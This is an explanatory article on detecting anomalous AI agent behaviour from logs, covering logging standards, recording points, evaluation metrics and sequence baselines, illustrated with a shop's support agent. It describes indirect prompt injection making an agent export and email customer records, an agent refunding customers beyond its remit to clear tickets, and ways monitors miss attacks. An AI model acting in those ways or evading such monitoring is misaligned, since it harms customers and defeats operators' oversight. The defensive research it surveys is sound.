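# Detecting Anomalous Behaviour in AI Agents from Logs and Interaction Graphs

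## What behavioural anomaly detection means for an AI agent

Behavioural anomaly detection supervises an AI agent by comparing its current behaviour with its past behaviour. A program builds a model of normal behaviour from records of the agent's past runs and raises an alarm when a new run departs too far from that model. Security researchers applied the same idea to computer users in the 1980s and to programs in the 1990s, because it does not require anyone to know in advance what will go wrong. Its drawback is that many departures from normal behaviour are harmless.

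### The agent, the session and the log

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. For example, an agent that answers customer complaints for an online shop might have five tools: `read_ticket` opens a complaint, `look_up_account` fetches the customer's orders and payments, `issue_refund` returns money, `send_email` sends a message to an address, and `export_records` saves customer data to a file. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice. The agent calls `read_ticket`, then `look_up_account`, finds the two payments, calls `issue_refund` with her account number and the amount, and finally calls `send_email`. Each of these requests, together with its arguments and the response, is a tool call. The whole run, from complaint to email, is a session, which many papers call a trace or trajectory.

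*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's behaviour as aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T), where the policy π picks the next action aₜ based on the history hₜ of earlier actions and their results, the objective G and the set of tools T. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the history, so the text of a complaint returned by a tool can change what the agent does three steps later.

A log is the stored record of a session. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes such logs as semi-structured. The recording software puts some of the content in a fixed format, such as the model's name and which operation triggered which, while the customer's words and the model's messages are free text.

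### How it differs from rules, permissions and filters

A detector gives each session an anomaly score and flags the session when the score reaches a threshold. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) writes the score as f(τ) and the threshold as θ, so the detector raises an alarm if f(τ) ≥ θ. Here τ is the session, a series of steps that each have a tool name, its arguments and the returned result. Most of the difficulty is in defining f, which has to include some representation of normal sessions, called the baseline.

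The shop could also control its agent with fixed rules, such as blocking any refund above 500 dollars until a manager approves it, but somebody has to think of each rule first. Liu and colleagues argue that trying to write a comprehensive set of rules for an agent takes extensive manual work and still leaves gaps. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) distinguished misuse detection, which looks for known patterns of intrusion, from anomaly detection, which assumes that nobody knows the pattern and that the intrusion will make the system behave differently. Security researchers still use this distinction.

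A permission check only determines whether the agent may call `export_records`. If the shop has granted that permission, the check passes whether the agent exports one account or all of them. *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, Sharad's 2026 post for the security-software company Splunk, similarly argues that identity shows who acted and authorisation shows whether they were allowed to, but neither shows whether anyone expected the action.

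A prompt filter checks one text at a time. It may block a complaint that contains the words "ignore your previous instructions", but it cannot detect that an agent opened one ticket and then looked up four hundred accounts, because each call looks ordinary by itself.

The other controls are still worth keeping. A refund limit is easy to run and exact, and when it blocks a payment everybody knows why, whereas the reason for an alert from most anomaly detectors is less clear.

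### Unusual and harmful are different properties

A baseline only records how common a behaviour is. As the support agent shows, common behaviour can be bad and rare behaviour can be good.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A customer paid twice; the agent refunds one payment and emails her. | A swindler claims that his parcel never came; the agent refunds an ordinary sum with the same four calls. |
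| **Unusual** | A customer asks for a copy of her own data; the agent calls `export_records` for the first time in months, for her account only. | Instructions buried in a ticket lead the agent to export every customer's records and email the file to a stranger. |

A detector that works exactly as intended flags the bottom row and passes the top row. It therefore raises a false alarm about the customer who wanted her own data, and misses the swindler at any sensible threshold. The top right-hand cell also has a worse version. If the agent was already sending account details to the wrong people during the weeks that supplied the baseline, the detector will have learned to treat that as normal.

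Telling the two bottom cells apart requires context as well as a count of rare events. In a discussion of employees who abuse their access, *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) says the judgement depends on the person's role, the current task, the data involved and the wider organisation. It attributes the high number of false positives from both rule-based and learned systems, far more than analysts can review, to this need for context. Wang and colleagues also note that some agent behaviour is anomalous only relative to the intent of the task. For example, exporting a record is correct when the ticket is a data request but odd when it is about a double charge, so a detector that reads only tool names cannot separate the two cases.

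### Errors, attacks and overreach

People build these detectors to find different things, including plain task errors. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of real agent runs, labels sessions in which, for instance, the agent ignored an error message or relied on weak evidence. Such mistakes don't always spoil the result. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents solve escape-room puzzles. They classed a failed action as a silent error if the agents still solved the puzzle, and as a loud error if they did not. Between 7.7% and 30.4% of the failures were silent, depending on the underlying model. For the support agent, opening the wrong account, noticing and then opening the right one would be a silent error, while sending the refund to the wrong customer would be a loud one. Detectors that had been given no labelled anomalies were often worse at catching loud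 errors than silent ones, since a wrong step that ruins the task can look plausible on its own.

Security teams worry most about outside attacks. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a tool will return, such as a ticket or a web page, and the agent follows them. The agent can carry out the attacker's wishes only by calling tools, which is why Abbasi and colleagues look for signs of hijacking in the logged calls.

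An agent can also exceed its remit without any prompting. Suppose the shop instructs its agent to clear the backlog, and the agent starts refunding customers who only asked a question, because a refund closes a ticket quickly. Nobody attacked it and no tool malfunctioned. Liu and colleagues trace anomalies to two primary sources, the user's instructions and the responses of tools, and this case fits neither well. Wang and colleagues divide anomalies more coarsely, into execution failures and safety risks. Five of the nine anomaly detection studies they compare cover safety risks, two cover execution failures and two cover both.

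A mass export could leave the same log whether the agent misread a request, followed an injected instruction or was trying to be thorough. The shop would respond differently in each case, but a high anomaly score does not identify the cause.

### Where the method comes from

Dorothy Denning proposed the general scheme in 1987. A system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports any anomalies. The scheme does not depend on the platform or the type of intrusion.

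Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to programs. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system such as "open" or "read". They slid a short window along the calls of normal runs and recorded in a database which call followed which, and at what distance. They then slid the same window along a new run and counted the pairs missing from the database. In their example, which looks three calls ahead, a run of eight calls that differs from the normal run in one place produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 database entries, so normal behaviour was compact enough for departures to show. They also noted that too narrow a definition of normal gives many false alarms, while too broad a definition misses intrusions, a trade-off that every later detector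 faces. Their method ignored the arguments of the calls, so if applied to the support agent, it would treat a refund of 20 dollars and a refund of 20,000 as the same event.

Commercial user behaviour analytics tools kept the focus on people by profiling each employee's activity. In 2015 the analyst firm Gartner coined the wider term user and entity behaviour analytics, which also covers devices, applications and servers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one version with a separate baseline for each person or machine account. This version raises alerts for new behaviour, such as a person's first use of a dataset, for activity counts far from their usual mean, and for activity at unusual hours.

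In *DeepLog* (2017), Du, Li and colleagues trained a neural network on ordinary server logs. The network takes the last few entries and assigns a probability to each type of entry that could come next. An entry that isn't one of the few most likely types is flagged as an anomaly. Other models check the numbers inside each entry and the time since the previous one. On a large log from a distributed file system, the researchers trained on less than 1% of the entries, all from normal operation, and report almost 100% detection accuracy on the rest. The approach relies on a fixed set of entry types, which these logs have because every entry comes from one of a constant number of print statements in the source code.

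### What changes with an agent

The support agent also has a short, fixed list of tools, but the content that passes through them is open-ended. If the agent sends an email promising a refund that the shop does not offer, the tool name, length and recipient are all normal, and only the meaning of one sentence is anomalous. Ma and colleagues contrast such anomalies with those in ordinary system telemetry, which tend to be unusual numbers or categories. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports from its own experiments that traditional unsupervised methods are efficient but miss nuances of meaning like this one.

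An agent can also reach the same goal in many ways. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinic's triage agent and a patient with both ankle pain and psychological discomfort. The agent can correctly consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. A database like the one Forrest and colleagues built would flag whichever order was missing from its training runs. This would seldom matter for a conventional program, because its code keeps the order of calls fairly steady, but an agent chooses its steps anew in each session.

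Finally, an agent does not keep working hours. The support agent issues refunds at three in the morning because that is when a customer complained, and it may handle forty tickets in a minute. Sharad warns that judging agents against a human baseline will produce many false positives, while a baseline for ordinary automation may miss the anomaly. He offers no measurements, and Splunk sells behavioural analytics, but the warning about human baselines follows from how they work, since they include hours and pace.

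### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the shop's staff read 1,000 sessions and find 50 in which something went wrong. Papers usually call those 50 the anomalies, though strictly they are the harmful sessions. A detector flagged 90 sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Something went wrong** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Harmless** | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| **Total** | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

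Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 out of 90, or 44%. Recall is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, 50 out of 950, or about 5%. The same 50 mistakes make precision look poor and the false-alarm rate look excellent, because precision compares them with 90 alarms and the false-alarm rate compares them with 950 harmless sessions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.44 × 0.80 / (0.44 + 0.80) = 0.57. Simple accuracy is of little use here, because this detector classifies 94% of sessions correctly and a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 95% correctly.

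All these figures are for one threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold, so computing it requires the scores themselves. It is the share of pairs, each made of one bad session and one harmless one, in which the bad session has the higher score. With 50 bad sessions and 950 harmless ones there are 47,500 pairs, and if the bad session scores higher in 42,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When harm is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.879 for a detector whose precision was 0.076 with attacks in 2% of sessions.

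### Training with and without labels

How well a detector scores depends heavily on the labels available for its training data. Unsupervised methods train on unlabelled sessions and look for those that differ from the rest. One-class learning uses only normal examples, as Forrest and colleagues and *DeepLog* did. Semi-supervised training adds a small number of labelled anomalies. Supervised training uses labelled examples of both normal and anomalous behaviour, as *OpenClawBench* did with 9,809 training sessions.

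Ma and colleagues compared 25 methods across these four settings, on single actions from their escape-room runs. The best AUROC was 0.60 without supervision (from a language model that received no examples), 0.70 with one-class learning, 0.80 with 5% labelled anomalies and 0.88 with full supervision. One of the one-class methods, which learn only from normal data, scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The gap between the best unsupervised and the best supervised method was 0.28, compared with about 0.20 on a standard benchmark of tabular data.

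Those labels were free because every puzzle had a known answer. The shop would have to pay people to read sessions, and might wait months for its first real attack. *TrajAD* (2026), which deals with procedural errors, makes up for the shortage of labels by perturbing correct sessions and completing them from the point of damage, although manufactured mistakes may differ from the ones agents really make. The escape-room runs contain errors but no attackers, so the gap may not be the same size for hijacked agents. Labels also help mainly with the kinds of trouble that somebody has already labelled. Du and colleagues rejected training on known anomalies because they wanted to detect types that nobody had seen yet.

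## Recording what the agent did

A detector can learn only from what the log contains, and nobody can later recover what the software didn't record. So before the shop picks a detection method, it has to decide where to record its support agent's behaviour, what to record and how. Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging studies under these three headings, which they split into ten criteria.

| | Criterion | What the log must contain | For the support agent |
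|---|---|---|---|
| **Where** | Execution | Events tied to one run | Every call for ticket 4417 has the same session number |
| | Invocation | Single calls to models or tools | The call to `issue_refund` |
| | Communication | Exchanges between agents or components | A handover to a second agent that checks for fraud |
| **What** | Execution context | States and identities that link events | Which agent holds the ticket, and whether it is still open |
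| | Inputs and results | The content itself | The amount of the refund and the payment service's reply |
| | Runtime metadata | Times, token counts, costs | The call took 640 milliseconds |
| | Reasoning | Plans or reasons that the agent writes out | "Two identical payments, so refund the second" |
| | Permissions | What the agent was allowed to do | Refunds up to 500 dollars |
| **How** | Integrated instrumentation | Data from code inside the agent's own software | A wrapper around the refund function |
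| | Boundary interception | Data from an interface outside it | A proxy in front of the payment service |

Under the criteria, a timestamp and an operation number don't count as inputs and results, and an agent's name doesn't count as permission information.

Most of the 16 studies record calls to models and tools and link them to a session. Fewer record what agents send each other, and fewer still record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues explain that a program can observe inputs, outputs and times directly, but someone has to expose reasoning and permissions deliberately. Their absence is a problem because a detector needs them to tell harmful sessions from merely unusual ones.

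### Recording inside the agent's software

The usual method is to wrap each function the agent can call. The wrapper runs the original function and saves its arguments, result and duration in a span, which is a timed record of one operation. A span also holds the identifier of the operation that triggered it, so the spans of a session form a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes conventions that fix the names of the fields in a span. For a call to a model, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* unconditionally requires only the type of operation and the provider, and recommends token counts. The messages sent to and from the model, the system instructions and the tool definitions are opt-in. An installation can therefore follow the conventions and keep none of the text that the agent read or wrote. A detector needs the conversation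 identifier to reconstruct a session, but the conventions require it only when the software has it available. Where an application manages its own conversation history, its developers may have to add the identifier themselves.

These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

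OpenTelemetry also advises existing recording software to keep using its old field names by default, so two agents in one company may record the same fact under different names. A detector that uses missing fields as a signal could then raise an alarm because of a software update. Operators can rename fields before storage, and Honeycomb, a monitoring company, documents a tool for this. Renaming doesn't resolve differences in meaning, though. Wang and colleagues warn that these can exist across frameworks even when records have the same structure. For example, one framework might log a retried refund as one call and another as two, which would affect any detector that counts calls.

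The larger weakness is that a wrapper records only the functions somebody wrapped. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the log may show that the script started but not what it did.

### Recording at a gateway

Wang and colleagues review a system by Mishra and colleagues that intercepts requests at a shared gateway, a server that every request from the agents to their tools must pass through. The system links each action to the agent that delegated it and the authorisation behind it. Another system in the review, Agent-Sentry, intercepts security-sensitive tool calls before they run, so the operator has a chance to stop them.

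A gateway can cover agents built on different frameworks, and a hijacked agent cannot easily tamper with the gateway's log on another machine. The gateway also records the request that was actually sent, which may differ from what the agent's software logged. But it misses the agent's plan and exchanges with the model, and any request that bypasses it. The shop's gateway would receive a refund request with an account number and an amount but no ticket number. With forty tickets open at once, matching requests to sessions by time would be guesswork, so the agent's software has to attach the session identifier to each request.

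### Recording in the operating system

Recording can also happen below the application, in the operating system. On Linux, a mechanism called eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the system, and run them whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. The kernel checks each program before accepting it. AgentSight and Agent-Warden both use eBPF to follow AI agents.

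*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSight, which reads the decrypted traffic between an agent and its model and also collects process, file and network events. AgentSight matches the two streams by which process started which, how close together events occurred and whether their arguments agree. A language model then interprets the result.

Agent-Warden, their own system, works without a language model and follows only processes and ordinary files. The operator designates certain processes as agents, and Agent-Warden marks them. The marks then spread by four rules:

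- A process that a marked process starts is marked too.
- A file is marked when a marked process writes to it.
- A process is marked when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent is marked.

Cui and colleagues write this as τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t)). τ is a row with one entry for each process or file, which is 1 if that process or file is linked to the agent and 0 if not. C describes the latest event as a table of zeros with a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. Multiplying τ by C gives the destination a 1 if the source already had one, and the "or" (∨) keeps every earlier 1.

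The researchers tested the rules on a task in which an agent started a script, the script wrote a temporary file and a second command renamed it. An unrelated program on the same machine later read the renamed file. Langfuse, a tool that records inside the application, captured the agent's own steps but couldn't follow the chain past the file, because nobody had instrumented the other program. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs (30 for each combination of two computers and two ways of storing the marks). Because the researchers had designed the task to produce this chain, the result shows that the rules work as written. The test didn't measure how many false links would build up on a busy server, where hundreds of programs might read one marked file for reasons unrelated to the agent.

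Agent-Warden added little overhead in an artificial test that ran a burst of 1,000 cycles of starting processes and handling files. On a desktop-class processor, the test ran 0.2% or 1.1% slower, depending on how Agent-Warden stored the marks. Both slowdowns were smaller than the standard deviation over 90 rounds. On a smaller ARM processor, the slowdown was 3.5%. Extra system processor time ranged from 0.6% to 3.7%. A real agent also spends time waiting for its model, so its relative slowdown would probably be smaller.

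Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts or network connections, so it would add little for the support agent, whose tools are mostly remote services. It is much better suited to a coding agent that runs many shell commands. It can also lose a file's mark when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

| Recording point | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | Messages, tool calls, exposed reasoning, session structure | Scripts and programs that nobody instrumented |
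| Gateway | Every request through it, from any framework | Plans, model messages, requests by other routes |
| Operating system, AgentSight | Model traffic, processes, files, network activity | Explicit links through a file to a later, unrelated reader |
| Operating system, Agent-Warden | Processes and files, including later readers | Prompts, model calls, network activity |

Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine internal and external recording. It would make sense for the shop to record both in the agent's software and at a gateway, because a refund that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's own log is suspicious, and no trained model is needed to detect it.

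### One tool call, field by field

Suppose the support agent refunds a double payment of $38.50. In the log entry below, field names that begin with `gen_ai` or `error` come from OpenTelemetry, and the others are plain names.

| Field | Value | What a detector needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `ticket-4417` | Grouping calls into a session, which every method requires |
| `span_id`, `parent_span_id` | `c81f`, `a20b` | Drawing the interaction graph; pointing an alert at the exact step |
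| `start_time`, `duration` | 03:12:07, 640 ms | Putting calls in order; noticing bursts |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | `support-01` | Finding the deviating agent in a group |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | `3.2` | Knowing when the baseline and the threshold may be out of date |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | Learning normal sequences of actions |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | account 90217, 38.50 dollars | Spotting odd amounts; drawing data-flow edges |
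| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | accepted, refund 5530 | Tracing which later steps used this output |
| `error.type` | absent | Separating failed calls and retries from successful ones |
| `task_text` | link to the customer's complaint | Letting a language-model judge compare the action with the request |
| `acting_for`, `credential` | customer service, `svc-refunds` | Attributing the action |
| `permission` | refunds up to 500 dollars | Recognising overreach; explaining the alert |

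The model's name and the token counts are in a separate entry for the model call that preceded the refund, and the conversation identifier links the two entries.

Some of these fields take almost no work to obtain. Honeycomb notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets the conversation identifier, model name and tool name automatically. A detector could use those three to learn which tool usually follows which. But a program needs the arguments and results of tool calls to draw data-flow edges. To establish that the refund went to the account that `look_up_account` had just returned, for example, it has to find the number 90217 in the result of one call and in the arguments of the next. Such content generally matters more to detection than metadata does.

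### Attributing actions to the agent

If a supervisor connects the agent to the payment service with her own login, the service logs the agent's refunds under her name, and an investigator can't tell them from refunds she made herself. A detector that profiles employees will also include the agent's pace and night-time work in her baseline, so after a few weeks a thief who uses her password at three in the morning will look normal. When several agents share a service account, it is just as hard to tell the agents apart.

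OpenTelemetry has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. As the company TinyFish points out, these fields show a developer which software ran, but an auditor wants to know who authorised it and under what constraints. The shop should give each agent its own credential and record the person or team it acts for in a separate field. The request must include both, or the payment service's log will still not show which agent acted and for whom.

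Handovers between agents make this harder. If the support agent asks a fraud-checking agent to approve a refund, complete logs of both agents' actions don't establish that the approval was for that refund. Wang and colleagues observe that the log must also preserve the relation between the two agents, which existing systems do inconsistently. Recording in the operating system partly helps with actions on a local machine. Agent-Warden follows the agent's process, so it can link a file to the agent even when the process runs under Maria's user account.

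### A proposal for signed event logs

A log is also only as trustworthy as the system that keeps it. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent events that would make tampering visible. It is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many internet standards. The draft has one author, from the company CyberSecAI Ltd. The IETF's status page listed the first version, of April 2026, as an individual draft without a publication stream. The current version dates from 26 August 2026 and expires on 27 February 2027. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes a different event model for finding the root causes of failures.

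In Sharif's scheme, the host (the system that runs the agent) writes an event for each action, with the agent's and host's identifiers, the time, a type and the details. Each event also has a sequence number and a hash of the previous event, a short code that changes if anyone alters that event's text. If somebody deletes event 14,822, the numbering has a gap and event 14,823 contains a hash that matches no remaining event. The host or the agent then signs each event with a cryptographic key. When the host signs on the agent's behalf, a separate field must identify the signer.

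The scheme's signatures show who wrote each entry and that nobody changed it later, but a compromised host with a valid key can sign a false entry or leave out a true one. The mandatory fields also don't include a session identifier. Each agent has a single chain, so an agent with forty open tickets would mix entries from all of them, and the operator would have to add session identifiers before using most of the methods that learn from whole sessions.

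For detection, the draft calls for one baseline over a recommended 24 hours and another over 90 days, so that if an attacker gradually shifts the agent's behaviour, the two will differ visibly. In its example, a shop's agent normally produces 8 events a minute and makes payments of about 40 dollars. A prompt injection then leads it to attempt 15 payments of 5,000 dollars to a new recipient within 30 seconds. Sharif gives no measurements, and almost any detector would catch such an obvious attack. A single payment of 45 dollars to a new recipient would barely change the event rate or the mix of events. Sharif also concedes that the framework can't detect a malicious agent that always stays within its baseline.

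### Privacy and storage

Full content is the most useful part of the log but also the most troublesome to keep. The support agent's log holds customers' names, complaints and payment details, which makes it a second customer database that the shop must protect. OpenTelemetry warns that its message fields are likely to contain personal data. Messages between agents raise the same issue. Wang and colleagues describe AgentLeak, a study which showed that sensitive information can pass between agents without ever appearing in the final output. A detector can catch such a leak only if the log includes those messages, and then the log also contains the leaked data.

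Sharif recommends that operators encrypt stored events, limit how long they keep them, and replace personal identifiers with hashes or tokens wherever the analysis only needs to match them. Tokens work well for account numbers. If the shop replaces 90217 with the same token everywhere, a detector can still check that the lookup and the refund concern the same account, or count how many accounts the agent opened in an hour. But replacing the text of the email that promises a refund the shop doesn't offer would hide the anomaly, which is in the wording. Sharif also accepts that erasing a customer's data may break part of the chain of hashes.

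Storage grows roughly with the square of the number of model calls, because OpenTelemetry's input field holds the chat history that the model received for each call. If every step adds k tokens to the history, n calls produce k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens of stored input. Twenty calls that add 500 tokens each produce 105,000 tokens, but storing each message once and referring to it from later calls reduces this to about 10,000. The same method works for tool definitions, which OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out by default because of their size.

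Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a random sample of sessions. A sample is enough to estimate average response time, but a shop that keeps one session in ten loses the records of about nine in ten attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest recording in more detail once something looks suspicious. The planted instruction may have come several steps earlier, however, so the shop would need to keep the full text of every session for at least a few days before trimming it.

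### When a detailed log lacks the evidence

Wang and colleagues conclude that whether a log provides enough evidence depends on the question being asked, not on the log's size or number of fields. Suppose an agent exports every customer's record, and the log holds every message, argument and result from that session. If the finance director had ordered the export by telephone, the log would not contain the order, and no analysis of it could establish that the export was legitimate.

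Later processing can't fill such gaps reliably. Watson, another system in the survey, reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help an investigator, but it is a model's inference rather than something the agent wrote, so the shop should label it as inferred and store it apart from the original record.

Wang and colleagues propose testing which types of record matter by withholding one type at a time. The shop could remove the tool results from its 1,000 reviewed sessions, retrain the detector and count how many of the 50 bad sessions it still flags. If it still flags 40 and false alarms don't rise, the tool results add little for that detector and that kind of trouble. They may still be essential for detecting an attack that isn't among the 50.

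## Learning normal behaviour from sequences of actions

### Choosing the training sessions

To train a detector on its log, the shop first has to decide which past sessions count as normal. Reading thousands of them is impractical, so it could keep only the sessions that ended well, although a good outcome doesn't prove that a session was clean. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, selected runs by outcome for agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They trusted only the runs that left the database in the correct final state, and scored other runs by their distance from the trusted ones. The shop could do something similar by checking that each refund matches a real double payment. But this check would also let into the training set a session in which the agent refunded the right customer and also emailed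 her details to a stranger.

How many sessions the shop needs depends on what the baseline has to estimate. One of the detectors that Naagarajan and Streif tested computes an embedding of the agent's messages in a run and measures how far it lies from the average of the trusted runs. With 21 trusted runs its AUROC was 0.857, and with only 3 it was still 0.776. (The first figure is flattering, because each trusted run helped to form the average that it was then compared with. Leaving each run out of its own average gives 0.805.)

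It takes far more sessions to capture rare behaviour than to estimate an average reliably. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 of the shop's sessions include a legitimate export. A random training set of 21 sessions has a 90% chance of containing none of them, since 0.995²¹ ≈ 0.90. The chance is still 61% with 100 sessions, and it falls below 5% only at about 600. Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026) warn in *ContraLog*, a study of server logs, that a detector may flag normal entries simply because the training data contained too few of them.

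Sessions can also be too short to learn from. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes runs of three to five calls, about the length of a session at the shop, as too short for modelling behaviour. It therefore joins 20 to 30 consecutive tasks of one simulated user into a session of about 51 calls, and trains on 24 such sessions per user. Scoring starts at the twentieth event, so 61% of events get a score. If the shop did the same, its detector would learn what a run of tickets usually looks like, but it would not score an attack in the first few tickets of each run.

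The choice of tasks also matters. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failing airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones (length alone had an AUROC of 0.740), while failing retail runs tended to be slightly shorter (0.456). They therefore fitted the length baseline separately for each domain. The shop could likewise keep one baseline for refund tickets and another for data requests, where an export is normal. Each baseline would then be built from fewer sessions. An attacker could also word a ticket as a data request so that an export is judged against the baseline that treats exports as normal.

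A baseline can also become less useful when the agent's behaviour changes. When the two researchers made the airline agent's choices more random, the AUROC of a detector with the old baseline fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Recomputing the baseline from the changed agent's successful runs raised the AUROC to 0.814.

### Misbehaviour in the training data

Bad sessions can get into the training data even when everyone is careful. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists errors in labelling, aligning, selecting and exporting data that can leave traces of an attack in a training set of supposedly normal records. At the shop, an attack that nobody has noticed yet would be enough to put bad sessions in the training data.

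Dietz and colleagues tested the effect of contaminated training data by relabelling some abnormal sequences as normal in logs from a distributed file system. With clean data, precision was 94%, recall 75% and F1 83%. The decline was moderate at 2% contamination, but at 5% precision was 64%, recall 60% and F1 62%. Half of the test sequences were normal, so these figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to about 33%. A detector that has learned some attacks as normal would be expected to miss more attacks, but the large increase in false alarms is harder to explain. It also means that operators can't assume contamination will make a detector raise fewer alarms.

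Some detectors are less affected by failed runs in the trusted set. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their trusted set until they made up 30% of it. The AUROC of the detector that compares the text of whole runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. A second detector compares the underlying model's internal activations at each step with those in trusted runs, and its AUROC hardly changed (0.842 before, 0.849 after). In most of the failed runs the agent gave up early, so nearly all their steps were normal and barely changed the activation baseline, which is built from individual steps. The text baseline uses one embedding per run, so each failure added its distinctive wording to the baseline. A session full of harmful steps would probably contaminate both baselines.

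### Counting which step follows which

The simplest sequence model is a Markov chain, which predicts the next step from the current one alone. A program builds it by counting. Suppose that in each of 1,000 past sessions the support agent called `look_up_account` once, and that these calls came next:

| Next call | Sessions | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | 900 | 0.900 | 0.15 bits |
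| `issue_refund` | 95 | 0.095 | 3.4 bits |
| `export_records` | 5 | 0.005 | 7.6 bits |

The surprise of a step is −log₂ p, where p is its probability, so each additional bit means the step is half as likely. With a threshold of 5 bits, the shop would get an alarm for every export and none for refunds or emails.

Suppose that once a year the shop's accountant files a ticket asking for all customer records for the auditors. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the accountant's account and exports the records. In another session, an instruction planted in a ticket leads the agent to export the same records for a thief. Both sessions contain the step from `look_up_account` to `export_records`, so both score 7.6 bits, and no threshold can separate them. If the planted instruction instead has the agent email the thief one account's details, that step scores 0.15 bits, the lowest value in the table.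 And if the agent had already made 50 exports in the 1,000 training sessions, most of them improper, an export would score only 4.3 bits and raise no alarm.

A more detailed model could distinguish the accountant from the thief. If all five past exports came from the accountant's tickets, a chain that also records who filed the ticket will have a count of zero for exports from anyone else's. A count of zero gives a probability of zero and infinite surprise, but many harmless steps will also be missing from a finite training set. The usual remedy, smoothing, adds a small constant α to every count. With five tools as possible next steps and 1,000 observations, an unseen step gets a probability of 1/1,005 if α is 1, which is 10 bits of surprise. If α is 0.1, it gets 13.3 bits. The scores of the strangest steps therefore depend partly on the choice of α.

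*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits smoothed Markov chains to agents' sessions to estimate their reliability, also includes a test of whether one step of memory is enough. A second-order chain predicts from the last two steps. With five tools it has 25 × 4 = 100 free parameters, compared with 5 × 4 = 20 for the first-order chain. The test computes

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the training sessions under the two chains and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. A positive result favours the first-order chain. For the support agent k₂ − k₁ is 80, so the longer memory has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 80 to justify itself. A few dozen short sessions will rarely manage that.

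The shop also has to combine the step scores into one session score. Adding them gives long sessions high scores even when every step is routine, since fifty routine steps of 0.15 bits come to about 7.6 bits, as much as one export. Averaging can hide a single unusual step, since a session of twenty steps that are all routine except for one export averages only 0.53 bits. Taking the highest score avoids both problems but ignores a series of mildly odd steps. Naagarajan and Streif compared such rules for their activation scores and found that the maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. It did well where one step, such as giving up, stood out, while the average of the three highest scores tended to work better in arithmetic tasks, where a mistake disturbed several steps slightly.

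Transition counts have performed modestly on real agent runs. The same researchers recorded which tool followed which in successful runs, then scored each new run by its share of unknown transitions plus its rate of immediate repeats. The AUROC was 0.619, lower than the 0.716 they got by counting steps. The method can miss an agent that stops too early, because stopping early creates no unusual transition. Sequence methods can also raise many false alarms. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that STIDE, a descendant of Forrest and colleagues' method for system calls, flagged 26 of 28 clean agent runs because they contained harmless new calls.

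Neural networks such as Du and colleagues' DeepLog can use a longer memory, but that doesn't guarantee better results. Dietz and colleagues retested DeepLog on file-system logs under stricter conditions, training it on the oldest sequences, testing it on the newest and keeping the short ones. Its precision was 39% and its F1 score 53%, whereas Du and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy.

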